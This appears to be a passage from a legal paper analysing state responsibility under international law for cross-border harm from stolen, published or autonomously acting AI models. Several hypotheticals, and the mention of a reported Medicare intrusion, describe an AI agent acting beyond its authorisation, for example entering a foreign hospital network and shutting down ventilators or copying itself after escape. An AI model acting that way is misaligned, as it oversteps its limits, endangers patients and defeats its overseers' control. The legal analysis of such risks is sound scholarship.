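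State B could argue that the Commission deliberately deleted the words that would have hurt State B most, since a thief's decision to attack a hospital is certainly an intervening decision of some kind. But the Commentary gives no reason for the change, and the Commission may only have been editing for style. It kept the stockpile example, which makes much the same point as the deleted words, and the requirement that the consequences flow from a physical quality. The deletion helps State B a little, mainly because State A can no longer quote the missing phrases as part of the test.

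Another passage gives State B only limited support. In its general commentary, the Commission noted that people had become better at tracing the chain of causation between an activity and its effects, including "the several intermediate links". A long chain is therefore probably acceptable, but the Commission was describing a physical one. The same sentence also appeared in the 1998 draft alongside the stricter wording, so the Commission is very unlikely to have meant it to relax the test.

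### Stolen weapons and stolen weights

The drafting history is more favorable to State B than the stockpile example. The example seems to rule out any claim based on theft, because the thieves' attack on the hospital corresponds to the use of the shells in war.

Quentin-Baxter supported the example with a 1976 agreement between France and the Soviet Union on preventing the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each country agreed to maintain its safeguards, improve them where it thought necessary, and notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to a harmful explosion. He thought human failings and outside events did not normally break the physical link, unless an event was so overwhelming that the original activity no longer mattered. He observed that sabotage "or other unlawful interference" might be among the largest risks. He also cited the 1963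 Vienna Convention on nuclear liability, under which the operator of a nuclear installation remains liable for damage caused by its material after a theft.

He seems to have meant to exclude a government's decision to go to war with its own weapons, but not a saboteur's detonation of a warhead. A criminal gang that steals a model isn't making policy for any state, so State B could argue that the exclusion didn't cover its case even before the Commission deleted the phrase.

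This is a good argument about the thief, but it doesn't show that the harm is a physical consequence. Nuclear material is already dangerous before it is stolen because its radioactivity harms people, and a careless thief can injure many people nearby without intending to. Stolen weights injure nobody until someone loads them onto a computer, runs the model and gives it access to a target. Quentin-Baxter's remarks mean only that an unlawful act doesn't break a physical link that already exists. Under the Articles, the question of whether the thief's choice relieves State A of responsibility arises only if State B can first find such a link.

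### Radio waves, broadcasts and data

The Commission's documents mention information that crosses borders, but only in passing. Quentin-Baxter put radio waves on his list and cited a 1973 telecommunications treaty that forbids stations from causing harmful interference to other countries' radio services.

Ten years later, the International Law Commission's *International Liability for Injurious Consequences of Acts Not Prohibited by International Law* (1994) cited two communications treaties in a footnote. One was the 1927 radiotelegraph convention, which also dealt with interference. The other was a 1936 convention on broadcasting in the cause of peace, which prohibits broadcasts designed to incite the people of another country to act against its internal order or security.

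Interference causes harm through the signal's frequency and strength, which are physical qualities. The content of the broadcast makes no difference, because a concert drowns out a distress call as effectively as static does. Incitement causes harm through people who understand the message and act on it, and the signal's strength matters only in getting the message to its audience.

The Commission cited the 1936 convention in a footnote to a paragraph on assessing risk in advance, and only as one of the treaties that imply a duty to do so. It did not consider whether inciting a riot would meet the physical-consequences test. The citation therefore doesn't help State B show that the Commission regarded harmful content as a physical consequence.

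An attack on a hospital's computers depends on content, as propaganda does, since the same electrical pulses in a different order would do nothing. But the attack doesn't require persuading anyone at the hospital, because the computer carries out the instruction automatically. Neither Quentin-Baxter's list nor the 1994 footnote includes computer data, so the drafters' treatment of communications leaves this case open.

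The 1994 commentary was much clearer about dangerous materials. It suggested that a state could recognise a risky activity by its energy source, the substances it handled or its closeness to the border. If a treaty listed a substance as hazardous, just working with it might indicate risk. These signs are of little use for AI, because weights aren't a substance and a model in the middle of a continent can reach a foreign network as easily as one near the border.

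Barboza (1993), who had succeeded Quentin-Baxter as Special Rapporteur, put it slightly more broadly in *Ninth Report on International Liability for Injurious Consequences*, writing that a state could often judge the risk from the substances handled "or the technology used". AI developers use technology, but he was explaining how a government might assess an activity without visiting the country at risk, not proposing to drop the physical link. The working group he chaired three years later kept that link in its strictest form.

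### Three ways to read the test

On the strict reading, weights are information, information is not physical in the relevant sense, and so the test is not met whatever happens abroad. This reading is simple, fits the natural forces on the 1984 list, and would give governments certainty about where their duties end.

This argument is too crude, and State A can make a better one. Suppose engineers in State A operate the gates of a dam in State B by remote control, and a software fault opens the gates and floods a village. If the engineers had pulled the gates open with a long steel cable, few people would doubt that the link was physical. It would be odd if the answer changed because they used a data cable. Paragraph 17 does not require a substance to cross the border, and the list includes radio waves, which are not a substance.

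**The outcome-based reading** starts with the harm. Patients have died or equipment has broken down in State B, and these are physical events, so the test is met. They are also harm under Article 2(b). State B can also appeal to the purpose in paragraph 16, because sabotaging a hospital is clearly different from setting monetary policy. Quentin-Baxter remarked that states often design rules in this order. They notice an injury, trace it to a cause abroad and then ask the other government to address the cause.

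This reading is appealing but has weak support in the text. If a physical injury were enough, the words "physical consequences" would add almost nothing to the definition of harm. The reading also treats the physical consequence and the harm as the same thing, although the Commission separated them. And it is inconsistent with the stockpile example, in which the Commission left out the results of firing a shell in a war, even though they are plainly physical.

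Under State B's proposed limit, even monetary policy would be covered again. If a rise in interest rates abroad forced a clinic to close and its patients died, their deaths would be physical consequences too. State B could reply that a court would know where to stop, but the court would then be applying a different limit from the one State B proposed.

Under **the intermediate reading**, computing is physical, but the harm doesn't result from its being physical. A data centre draws power, gives off heat and can catch fire. If its backup generators sent fumes across the border, the damage would meet the test as easily as the damage at Trail did. If a model trained in the same building later disabled a hospital abroad, the generators and chips would be necessary for the harm, as a printing press is for a libel, but the harm would come from what the model could do and what somebody used it for.

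This reading fits paragraph 17 best because it makes neither of the two requirements redundant. It also explains the case of the shells. An accidental explosion results from their explosive filling, which is a physical quality of the stockpile, but a war does not.

Its weak point is the word "quality". A model's abilities depend on the physical state of memory chips, which other chips read and act on. State B could argue that this physical state is the quality that matters, much as an explosive is dangerous because of how its atoms are arranged, not how much it weighs. A comparison with biology is the best test of that argument.

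### A virus and its genome sequence

A laboratory in State A that keeps live samples of a dangerous virus easily meets the test. If a researcher is accidentally infected, the disease can spread to State B without anyone having to make a decision along the way. Disease was on Quentin-Baxter's list, and another member of the Commission, Ni Zhengyu, mentioned contagious diseases in the 1984 debate. In 1996 the working group included the new ability to manipulate micro-organisms among the developments that could have unpredictable consequences and injure other states.

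Now suppose that a computer in the same building holds the virus's genome sequence, the order of the chemical letters in its genetic material. To cause an outbreak from this file, someone would have to obtain it, have the genetic material made, turn that into a working virus in a laboratory and release it. If thieves did this, the outbreak would look more like the use of the stockpiled shells than like their accidental explosion. On the intermediate reading, the outbreak would fall outside the Articles.

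Yet the virus and the file contain largely the same information. The virus is dangerous because it holds that information in a chemical form that a living cell will act on. So the strict reading must be wrong to treat information as legally harmless in every form. Its legal status seems to depend on whether it is in a form that can do damage without a further human project to put it into effect.

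Weights on a disk correspond to the sequence, while a running model with tools and a network connection is closer to the virus. It acts in successive steps, responds to what it finds, and may reach a computer abroad without anyone having approved that step. State B can therefore make its argument about "quality" more precise by saying that the relevant physical activity is operating the agent, and that storing the weights only prepares for it.

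The comparison is inexact in two ways, with opposite implications. Turning a sequence into a virus takes specialised laboratory skill, whereas running a copy of the weights takes suitable hardware and fairly ordinary technical knowledge. Stolen weights are therefore easier to use than a stolen sequence, and in that respect somewhat closer to the virus. But an agent needs machines that people have built, switched on, connected and failed to secure, whereas a virus can use any susceptible person as a host. A tribunal that still had Quentin-Baxter's natural forces in mind would notice that difference, even though his reference to a natural law is no longer in the text.

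### Applying the readings to the three routes

The table applies the three readings to each route to harm. Its first row concerns ordinary pollution from a data centre, for comparison.

| What happens | Strict reading | Outcome-based reading | Intermediate reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator fumes damage crops abroad | Met | Met | Met |
| Theft and misuse injures patients | Not met | Met | Not met |
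| Deliberate publication leads to injured patients | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Unauthorised model action injures patients | Not met | Met | Arguable |
| Any route leads only to copied files or stolen money | Not met | Not met | Not met |

Harm from theft and misuse does not count as a physical consequence on the intermediate reading, because the thieves take information at rest and the injury results from their use of it. When a stockpile explodes, the explosion itself kills people. A theft of weights injures no one by itself, and some thefts will never lead to any injury, so State B would struggle to describe the theft as the "disastrous misadventure".

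State B's case is even harder if the weights were published deliberately. The closest parallel in the drafting record is opium. Quentin-Baxter wrote that neither growing the poppy nor trading in opiates "in itself entails a physical consequence with transboundary effects". States had nevertheless agreed to reduce cultivation and regulate the trade, because these measures might work better than each country's efforts to stop smugglers at its own border.

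Quentin-Baxter contrasted this with household detergents, which seem just as innocent when sold. Their normal use inevitably contaminates waste water, some of which flows into rivers that cross borders. A 1968 European agreement therefore required governments to keep certain products off the market if their synthetic detergents were less than 80% biodegradable. A published model is more like opium, since most people who download it will harm nobody abroad and no physical process carries the harm from the download to a hospital. Quentin-Baxter gave both examples to describe rules that went beyond the scope of his Article 1, so they are poor evidence that the existing Articles cover AI, though they are good precedents for a treaty on it.

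State B's case is strongest when a model acts without authorisation. Suppose an agent under test in State A enters a hospital network in State B and shuts down the ventilators. No outsider is involved, so the injury comes directly from the activity as the company carries it out, and "misadventure" describes it quite well.

State A would reply that the agent's commands did damage through their content, whereas a physical quality means something like heat, pressure or toxicity. State B could answer that the ventilators stopped because their makers had built them to stop on receiving such a command, and that this is as mechanical as a spark reaching gunpowder. State B's argument is reasonable, but to accept it a tribunal would have to extend the idea of a physical quality beyond the matter, energy and living things that the drafters discussed, so State A probably has the stronger case on the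 wording alone. The Medicare intrusion would not have settled the point even if Australia had sued, because the agent obtained files and broke nothing.

### Lost data and lost money

Even the outcome-based reading needs some way to decide which outcomes are physical. A dead patient or a burnt-out pump plainly qualifies. An attacker who erases a hospital's records also causes a physical change in the literal sense, because the surface of the disk changes, but saving any document does the same. If such tiny changes were enough, the test would exclude no computer attack.

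A more sensible test would be whether a person was injured or equipment stopped working. Erased records might still count as damaged property, if data is property. The Commission did not say whether it is, and called its definition of harm "self-explanatory". Copied files are a weaker case, because the owner still has the originals. Fraud is weaker again, because money moves between accounts and nothing breaks. A fall in share prices after an attack would be even further from physical harm.

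Financial loss can matter when it results from a physical event. The Trail tribunal awarded money for damaged land. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 crashed in Canada, one issue was whether the 1972 treaty on damage by space objects required the Soviet Union to repay the substantial costs of Canada's investigation. The crash was clearly physical, and the dispute was about which of its costs counted as "damage". State B's bill for rebuilding a hospital's network would raise a similar issue, but only after State B had shown that the bill resulted from a physical consequence.

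An attack can also move from one category to another. If criminals lock a hospital's records, surgeons postpone operations, and a patient dies a week later, the outcome-based reading might place the attack outside the Articles at first and within them only after the death. That would be awkward for rules on prevention, which have to guide State A before anyone knows how the attack will turn out. State B can fairly answer that a risk of injury is enough, and that locking a hospital's records creates one.

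### Did the Commission leave room for new technology?

State B could also argue from the text that the Commission did not want to confine the Articles to the hazards of 1984. Besides refusing to attach a list of activities, the Commission admitted that it "cannot forecast all the possible future forms" of transboundary harm.

Because the Articles don't list the activities they cover, they can apply to a new industry, but only if it meets all four criteria, including physical consequences. The Commission wrote that the criteria clarified the scope "in any case", and the scope depends on them even more without a list. The members' reasons for omitting a list were also more mixed than the 2001 text suggests. In 1996 and 1998, some were open to a list but thought it too early to draw one up, and would have preferred technical experts to do it at a treaty conference.

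In context, the remark about forecasting concerns where harm may occur, which is the subject of the paragraph it comes from. The Commission had just explained that the Articles protect a state's ships and platforms on the high seas as well as its territory. It went on to stress the distinction between the state that conducts an activity and the state that suffers from it, and in the 1996 version it added that this distinction was one of territory, jurisdiction and control. State B could quote the broad word "forms", but that word would carry little weight against two paragraphs written specifically to explain the physical-consequences test.

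### The better reading, and what could displace it

The text best supports the intermediate reading, under which the Prevention Articles do not cover harm from stolen or published weights, even if people die. They might cover injury or broken equipment from unauthorised model action, though State A has the stronger argument there too. Customary law may still cover more harm than the Articles do, because the physical-consequences test was written to limit the scope of the Articles, not the older no-harm rule.

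The conclusion about stolen weights is fairly firm because it rests on both the requirement and the example. The conclusion about unauthorised action is much less firm. A judgment that treated disabling foreign machinery by computer as a physical consequence could overturn it most directly. The position could also change if enough governments stated that they read the Articles this way. Records from 1998 to 2001 might show that the Commission deleted the two phrases to widen the test, which would help State B on every route.

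The answer could also depend on the technology. If an escaped model could copy itself from machine to machine and keep doing damage without anyone directing it, the comparison with a virus would be much closer, and the theft of its weights might begin to look like the escape of something dangerous in itself. A model that ran a chemical plant or a power grid near a border would be a simpler case, because its mistakes could release gas or cut off power, and State B could complain about those effects in the ordinary way.

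States don't have to wait for this question to be settled. The Commission pointed out that they can specify which activities the rules cover, either in a regional or bilateral agreement or in their own legislation. Two governments could, for example, agree to include frontier models by name.

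## Does a thief's or attacker's choice break the link to the developer?

Suppose States A and B had agreed to treat frontier models as hazardous, or a court had decided that customary law covered them. State A would still have the obvious defence that criminals stole the weights and criminals attacked the hospitals, and that the company that trained the model wanted neither.

State B can accept all of that. Under the rules that the International Court of Justice applied in its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica genocide, a state is responsible for its own officials and for people who act on its instructions or under its control. A criminal gang normally falls into neither group, so the attack isn't State A's act. State B is complaining that State A failed to guard against the gang. International tribunals have upheld roughly similar complaints since the nineteenth century, though under conditions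 that only partly fit State B's case.

### The ships from Liverpool

During the American Civil War, the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states, had warships built in private yards in Britain, which had declared itself neutral. American diplomats warned the British government about one of them, first known as "290", while it was under construction at Liverpool. The government ordered its detention too late to stop it leaving. Two other ships from Britain helped to equip and arm it near Terceira in the Azores. Under the name *Alabama*, it captured dozens of American vessels.

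In 1871 the two countries signed the *Treaty between the United States and Great Britain*, which sent the American claims to five arbitrators. Each side chose one, and the heads of state of Italy, Switzerland and Brazil chose the others. The treaty also gave them three rules to apply. The first required a neutral government to use due diligence to stop anyone fitting out or arming a ship in its jurisdiction if it had "reasonable ground to believe" that the ship was meant for war against a friendly power. The government had to use the same diligence to stop such a ship from leaving.

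Britain wanted this diligence measured by what governments ordinarily do at home. The American definition, which the International Law Commission quotes in full, explicitly covered wrongdoing by others. It required a neutral state to use "active vigilance" and every other means in its power, "through all stages of the transaction", and to "deter designing men from committing acts of war" on its soil. That duty to deter would be pointless if the wrongdoers' own choices completely excused the state.

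*The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims*, issued by the Tribunal of Arbitration, held that neutral governments had to exercise due diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that a warring country would face if they failed. It found that Britain had failed to do this in the case of the *Alabama* because, despite the warnings, it took no effective measures in time. All five arbitrators agreed on this, although the British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, gave separate reasons and refused to sign the award. The tribunal awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold for its claims as a whole, by four votes to one.

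State A would rather rely on the *Shenandoah*, which left London as a merchant ship, the *Sea King*, and became a Confederate cruiser only near Madeira. The arbitrators held unanimously that Britain had not been negligent up to that point. A general-purpose model is more like the *Sea King* than like a warship under construction, since little about it shows what a particular thief will do with it.

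But the *Shenandoah* later called at Melbourne and secretly enlisted men there. By three votes to two, the tribunal found the local authorities negligent and held Britain responsible for everything the ship did after leaving port. The negligence mainly concerned the enlistment of extra crew, yet the arbitrators gave no sign of asking whether the ship would have done the same damage without them. A court that took such a loose approach to causation would help State B.

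In the award, the tribunal also refused to let "the ultimate step, by which the offense is completed" absolve the offender. It was rejecting the idea that the Confederacy could cure a breach of neutrality by later commissioning the ship as a warship. State B's lawyers would probably quote this passage too, because it sounds like a general rule that a later wrongdoer does not release an earlier one. But the "offender" seems to be whoever fitted out the ship, so the passage doesn't settle whether a careless government can blame a thief.

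The award also has a more basic weakness as a precedent, because Britain stated in the treaty that it could not accept the three rules as law in force when the ships sailed. It agreed only that the arbitrators should assume it had undertaken to act on them. The result was still controversial in London in March 1873, when Gathorne Hardy moved in the House of Commons that the tribunal's interpretation would impose obligations "hitherto unknown to International Law", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

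The rules also concerned neutrality in wartime, and the Liverpool yard had built a warship for people who meant to fight with it. A developer whose weights are stolen in a burglary had no dealings with the burglars. The arbitration is good evidence that a duty of prevention can cover other people's crimes once two states have accepted such a duty, but State B would have to find another source for the duty itself.

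### The mines in the Corfu Channel

One possible precedent is the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), in which nobody had agreed any special rules in advance. On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the strait between Corfu and Albania, along a channel that the Royal Navy had earlier swept for mines. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine off the Albanian coast. The *Volage* took her in tow and struck another. Britain put the casualties at 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same channel, and the evidence showed that someone had laid them recently.

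Britain never fully dropped the allegation that Albania had laid the mines itself, but it offered hardly any evidence, and Albania said it had no navy. Britain's main case was that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen crews loading mines onto two ships at the port of Sibenik. The Court thought this evidence insufficient for such a grave charge and concluded that the minelayers remained unknown. The case is therefore useful to State B, which may never find out who attacked its hospitals.

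Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The Court held that Albania's control over its waters did not by itself prove this knowledge, make Albania responsible, or shift the burden of proof. But because a state with exclusive control of a place can keep others from collecting evidence there, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. The inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

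The Court had plenty of circumstantial evidence. Albania kept a close watch on the strait and had fired towards British cruisers that May. Its look-outs had orders to report every movement in the channel. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts estimated that laying the mines had taken between two and two and a half hours. In January 1949 the experts sent a small, blacked-out motor ship past a look-out point on a moonless night and could hear its engine from 1,800 metres away.

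Albania's behaviour afterwards also counted against it. It protested loudly about the British minesweeping but did not protest about the minefield or open an investigation, even though laying the mines without its permission would have seriously violated its sovereignty.

The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5. It concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge. Albania therefore had to notify shipping in general or, if there was no time for that, at least warn the approaching ships. This duty rested partly on the principle that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Albania's look-outs had reported the British squadron almost two hours before the first explosion, but the authorities did nothing.

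Albania's counsel had conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had known in time to give a warning. The Court therefore mainly had to decide what Albania knew, and had less reason to explore how far the duty extended.

### Knowing about a wrong and foreseeing a risk

The Corfu Channel duty and the no-harm rule both make a state answer for its own carelessness about harm to others, but their conditions are quite different. The Corfu Channel duty applies only when someone is using the state's territory for an act against another state's rights and the government knows it. The no-harm rule usually applies to a lawful business, such as smelting, and to a danger that a properly informed government would foresee.

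If State A never asked its developers about security, State B has a strong argument under the no-harm rule, under which governments should look for foreseeable risks. But the same failure might be State A's best defence under the Corfu Channel duty, since officials who never ask are less likely to know.

Corfu Channel would therefore give State B little help before the theft, because State A could know only that its territory might be used wrongfully. After the theft, State B would have to specify what State A knew. Knowing about a stolen model reveals less than knowing about a minefield in a shipping lane, which has one obvious effect, because the model might be used for something harmless, such as writing advertising copy. If the company told a ministry that its weights had been stolen, the ministry would know about a crime against the company, but not necessarily about any planned attack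 on State B. State A could then argue that it didn't know about the attack, but that defence would quickly fail if its intelligence service had heard the thieves discussing hospitals as targets.

Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, read the Corfu Channel duty more broadly. They argue that it requires states to prevent and stop acts that they "know or should know" come from their territory, that it covers private wrongdoers, and that it applies to the development and use of AI. If they are right about "should know", the gap between the two duties is much smaller.

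The judgment gives them some support. The Court held that territorial control alone does not prove that a state knew "or ought to have known" of a wrongful act, which suggests that other evidence might prove it. But the Court then found actual knowledge, so it did not have to decide whether anything less was enough. Coco and Dias were also writing in 2021, and their examples of AI-enabled wrongs include disinformation spread through social media recommendation algorithms. Stolen weights are a harder case because the wrongful use may happen long after the theft and in another place.

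### The duty to prevent genocide

A state can sometimes breach a duty to prevent crimes that other people commit outside its territory. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces took the enclave of Srebrenica, and some of their commanders decided to kill the Muslim men there. Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Yugoslavia, later Serbia, at the International Court of Justice. In 2007 the Court held that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor directed or controlled the people who did, but that it had breached a separate duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent it.

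The Court found that Belgrade's political, military and financial ties with the killers gave it more influence over them than any other party to the Convention had. Belgrade may not have known for certain that genocide was imminent, but it could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk. It therefore had to use all the means reasonably available to it. The Court found that Belgrade had done nothing, while claiming to be powerless.

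The part about risk would help State B, because awareness of a serious risk is easier to prove than knowledge of a particular plot. It would also help that the killers' own decision didn't excuse Belgrade. But the duty came from a treaty that deals only with genocide, and the Court tied it to influence over the killers. State A has no comparable influence over thieves it can't identify. It does have influence over the developer, whose security it could inspect and regulate. But that is an argument about supervising a risky business, so State B would again have to rely on the no-harm rule.

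The Court also held that a state can breach this duty only if genocide actually takes place. That holding does not support a claim that State A has already breached its duty by tolerating poor security.

### Failing to take care and causing the loss

Whether State A failed to take care and whether that failure caused the injuries in State B are separate questions, though people often conflate them. The Genocide judgment shows why each needs its own answer.

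The International Court of Justice found Belgrade in breach because it had the means to try to prevent the genocide and manifestly did not use them. Bosnia did not have to prove that Belgrade definitely had the power to prevent it. For compensation, however, the Court had to conclude with sufficient certainty that proper efforts would have averted the killings, and it could not. Bosnia therefore got a declaration that Belgrade had broken the Genocide Convention, but no money for the failure to prevent.

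The other two tribunals were less strict. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court went directly from finding that Albania had failed to warn to holding it responsible for the explosions and deaths, with a duty to pay. That was probably reasonable, since a captain who hears about a minefield ahead is likely to stop. In the *Alabama* case, the arbitrators focused on which losses to count. They refused the cost of chasing the cruisers because they could not properly separate it from the general expenses of the war, and future earnings because they were too uncertain. A court hearing State B's claim would have some freedom to choose between these approaches.

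Under a strict approach, State B would have to prove both that adequate security would have stopped the theft and that the attack on the hospitals would have failed without the stolen model. Suppose, with invented figures, that adequate security would have stopped 80% of thefts like this one, and that without the stolen model the attack had only a 50% chance of failing, because the criminals could have tried a freely available model instead. If the two figures are independent, the probability that State A's carelessness made the difference is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. State B would lose under a "more likely than not" test, even though State A was plainly careless.

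If the stolen model were so much better that the attack would have failed 90% of the time without it, the probability would rise to 0.72. State B would then pass the "more likely than not" test. The Court gave no figure for the "sufficient degree of certainty" it required in 2007, so it is unclear whether 72% would be enough.

How much the thief's choice matters depends on the stage of the legal analysis. It is a poor answer to the claim that State A took too little care, because good security is meant to guard against thieves. States accept similar reasoning in treaties that require them to protect nuclear material against theft. State A could reply that the Commentary's stockpiled-weapons example leaves out harm from the deliberate use of dangerous things, but that argument is about the scope of the Articles and has little to do with causation.

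The choice matters more when State B claims compensation. A determined thief might have beaten even excellent security. The thief may also not be the person who uses the weights. If a dishonest employee sold a copy to a rival company, and two years later someone stole it from the rival, retrained it and attacked a hospital, the original lapse would be a rather remote cause. It is not obvious where in such a chain State A's responsibility ends. Foreseeability seems the most sensible guide, and under it the case for holding State A responsible should be much stronger after a quick sale to extortionists than after a series of accidents over several years.

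### An attacker inside State A

In the simplest version of the hypothetical case, the gang copies the weights from the company's servers, runs the model on rented computers and attacks the hospitals, all from within State A. State B can then make two complaints. It can argue under the no-harm rule that State A should have required better security before the theft. It can also argue under Corfu Channel that State A allowed criminals to use its territory against State B, but this complaint covers only the period after State A knew what the gang was doing.

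State B would find it difficult to prove that knowledge. Albania had look-outs above a narrow strait, whereas a ministry cannot see what customers are doing inside a private data centre, and the attack might be over in minutes. State B would have a much stronger case if the company that rented out the computers had reported suspicious activity and officials had ignored it.

State B should also promptly ask State A for an explanation. In Corfu Channel the Court held that a state can't evade such a request simply by pleading ignorance, and may have to give some details of the inquiries it made. A refusal to investigate could then become evidence against State A, as it did against Albania.

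### An attacker in a third state

The gang might instead be in State C. It breaks into the company's servers from there, copies the weights and attacks State B from computers in State C. The theft is a wrong against the developer, but the attack no longer comes from State A's territory. The Corfu Channel duty to stop the attack falls mainly on State C, if its government knows about it. State A is still bound by the no-harm rule, which it may have breached by tolerating poor security at the company before the theft.

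The *Alabama* case is State B's best authority here. The ship took on its weapons near Terceira and did its damage at sea, yet the tribunal held Britain responsible because the government had failed to act at Liverpool. State A's failure would likewise have occurred at the company's premises, wherever the thieves went afterwards. State A could fairly reply that an agreed rule required Britain to stop such ships from leaving port, and that states have agreed no such rule for model weights.

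State C's carelessness shouldn't excuse State A's, but it would complicate the claim for compensation. State A could argue that State C had the last clear chance to stop the attack. State B could reply that either state could have prevented the attack by doing its job. None of the three decisions settles how to divide the loss between two careless governments.

State A would also have to act after the theft. The Tribunal of Arbitration criticised Britain for pursuing the *Alabama* too imperfectly to achieve any result and for freely admitting the ship to colonial ports. State A could share evidence with State C, stop the thieves from renting computers on its own territory and warn other governments. A warning would be especially important because its effect is relatively easy to prove. If a warning would have given State B's hospitals time to disconnect their systems, State A's failure to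 give one would start to resemble Albania's failure to warn ships in *Corfu Channel*.

### When there is no thief

If the developer deliberately publishes the weights, an attacker still has to choose to misuse them, but State A can no longer blame a thief for making them available. State A may have known about the release beforehand, since companies often announce releases in advance. Its best comparison is again the *Sea King*, which left port as an ordinary merchant ship. That comparison is much weaker if tests before the release showed that the model could disable hospital networks and that users could easily remove its safeguards. As far as the arbitrators could tell, nobody in London had comparable warning about the *Sea King*.

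Causation is easier to prove in one respect after a model is published, because there is little doubt about where the attacker got it. But if equally capable models are available from several countries, each home state could argue that the attacker would have used another one. If courts always accepted that argument, no state would have to pay compensation in these cases, however foreseeable the attack was. Courts might therefore relax the strict approach here, though no tribunal had to address this problem in any of the three decisions.

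Unauthorised model action involves no human wrongdoer. A court would probably not treat the model's choice like a thief's, even if State A argued that the model chose for itself, because the developer was operating the model and its controls should prevent the model from exceeding its limits. State B would only have to show that better controls, such as a properly closed network, would have kept the model out of State B's hospitals. Engineers could often determine this from the logs, if the developer hands them over.

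On a narrow reading, the Corfu Channel duty to warn binds a state only if it has actual knowledge of the danger. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare intrusion for at least four weeks before it told Australia. Unless American officials knew about the intrusion, the duty on that reading did not bind the United States during those weeks. Ignorance is a weaker excuse under the no-harm rule, because a careful government might have required the company to report the intrusion as soon as it found it.

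## Does the customary no-harm rule reach beyond environmental damage?

State B's best arguments so far have relied on the no-harm rule, which covers lawful businesses and doesn't require State A to know about any particular crime. State A can reply that the International Court of Justice has applied the rule to rivers and the climate, but never to an attack on a computer.

This reply conflates what the rule protects with how the harm arrives. The rule has protected people and property as well as land since the Trail award. But the injury at Trail came through the air, and the harm in the Court's later decisions came, or might have come, through water, soil or the atmosphere. Disabling a hospital in State B therefore causes a kind of harm the rule already covers, but by a route that these cases did not involve.

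### What the International Court has decided

In its 1996 advisory opinion on the threat or use of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice recognised that states have a "general obligation" to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction and control respect the environment in other countries and in areas that no state controls. Kenny (2023), in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*, notes that this was the first time the Court affirmed that such a customary duty had developed in environmental law.

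The Court made this statement briefly in a long opinion, and no state was accused of polluting another. It also said that the environment is not an abstraction but includes people's living space and health. State B could cite that remark in its favor, but a hospital's computer network is hardly part of anyone's environment in the sense the judges meant.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina objected to pulp mills on the Uruguayan bank of the river the two countries share, relying on a treaty they had signed in 1975. The Court used customary law to help interpret the treaty, and held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. Argentina won on procedure because Uruguay had not informed it properly, but it failed to prove that the mill was polluting the river.

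The reasoning in *Pulp Mills* helps State B more than the result does. The Court traced the duty of prevention to the due diligence that a state owes in its territory, citing the *Corfu Channel* judgment, which concerned mines, not pollution. State B can argue that the environmental rule is part of an older and wider duty. State A can answer that the Court stated the rule itself in terms of the environment and described it as part of the law "relating to the environment".

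The Court decided two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua in 2015. One concerned a road that Costa Rica had built along the San Juan River, which Nicaragua said was washing sediment into the water. Nicaragua did not prove that the road had caused significant harm across the border, but the Court found that Costa Rica should have assessed the risk before building. It explained that the duty to assess is not limited to industrial projects and applies generally to proposed activities that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. That wording would help State B, but the next sentence of the judgment refers again to "environmental harm".

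By 2015 the rule covered factories, roads and dredging, and the Court had not asked for evidence of how states treated each activity. Any harm from each of these activities would have come down a river.

### The climate opinion of July 2025

The Court widened the rule considerably in its advisory opinion on climate change. Carbon dioxide from one country mixes with emissions from other countries and warms the whole planet, so a flooded island state can't trace its losses to a particular source. The Court held that the duty of prevention still applies, because it covers harm to the climate system as well as direct harm across a border.

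Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, describes what the Court required of governments. They have to take appropriate measures in light of scientific information, international standards and their own capabilities, and they must be vigilant in enforcing them. Whether a state has done enough is an objective question. The standard varies with the circumstances, but the Court called it "stringent", and Ridings concludes that nobody can now dismiss due diligence as "all things to all people". (She also points out that the Court didn't explain what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one.)

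The Court also held that a state may be responsible if it fails to limit private companies' emissions through regulation. This is the nearest parallel to State B's complaint, because a government that leaves its AI developers unregulated has made the same sort of omission, even though the developers are private companies.

The opinion also helps State B with distance. After 2025, harm does not fall outside the rule merely because it arrives by an indirect route, so State A could not rely solely on the fact that the stolen model reached the hospitals through a gang and rented computers in State C. But the Court did not extend the rule to information. It extended it to more of the physical world, since greenhouse gases are physical, and it was discussing significant harm to the environment throughout.

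*Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (Oyarzábal 2026) reports that several states argued in the climate proceedings that due diligence extends beyond purely environmental harm and has no threshold of significance. The Court could answer the climate question without accepting or rejecting that argument. The notice of a lecture by Ridings, published by the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, includes the question of whether the Court has "opened the door" to a general customary duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or has confined due diligence to a standard attached to other duties. If Ridings, whom the International Law Commission appointed to study due diligence, treats this as an open question, State B can't claim that the Court has answered it.

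### Cyber operations as a test

Outside environmental damage, cyber operations are the closest comparison to AI. The harm travels as data, the attackers are often private, and the victim may blame a government that did nothing to stop them. States have also debated how international law applies to cyber operations for more than a decade, so there is much more evidence of their views on this than on AI.

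The best-known statement of the rules is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of experts wrote under the auspices of a NATO-accredited research centre. It isn't a treaty, and the experts weren't speaking for their governments. Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or computer infrastructure under its control, to be used for operations that affect other states' rights and "produce serious adverse consequences" for them. That threshold is higher than the significant harm in the Prevention Articles. The experts took the duty from *Corfu Channel* and treated it as existing law.

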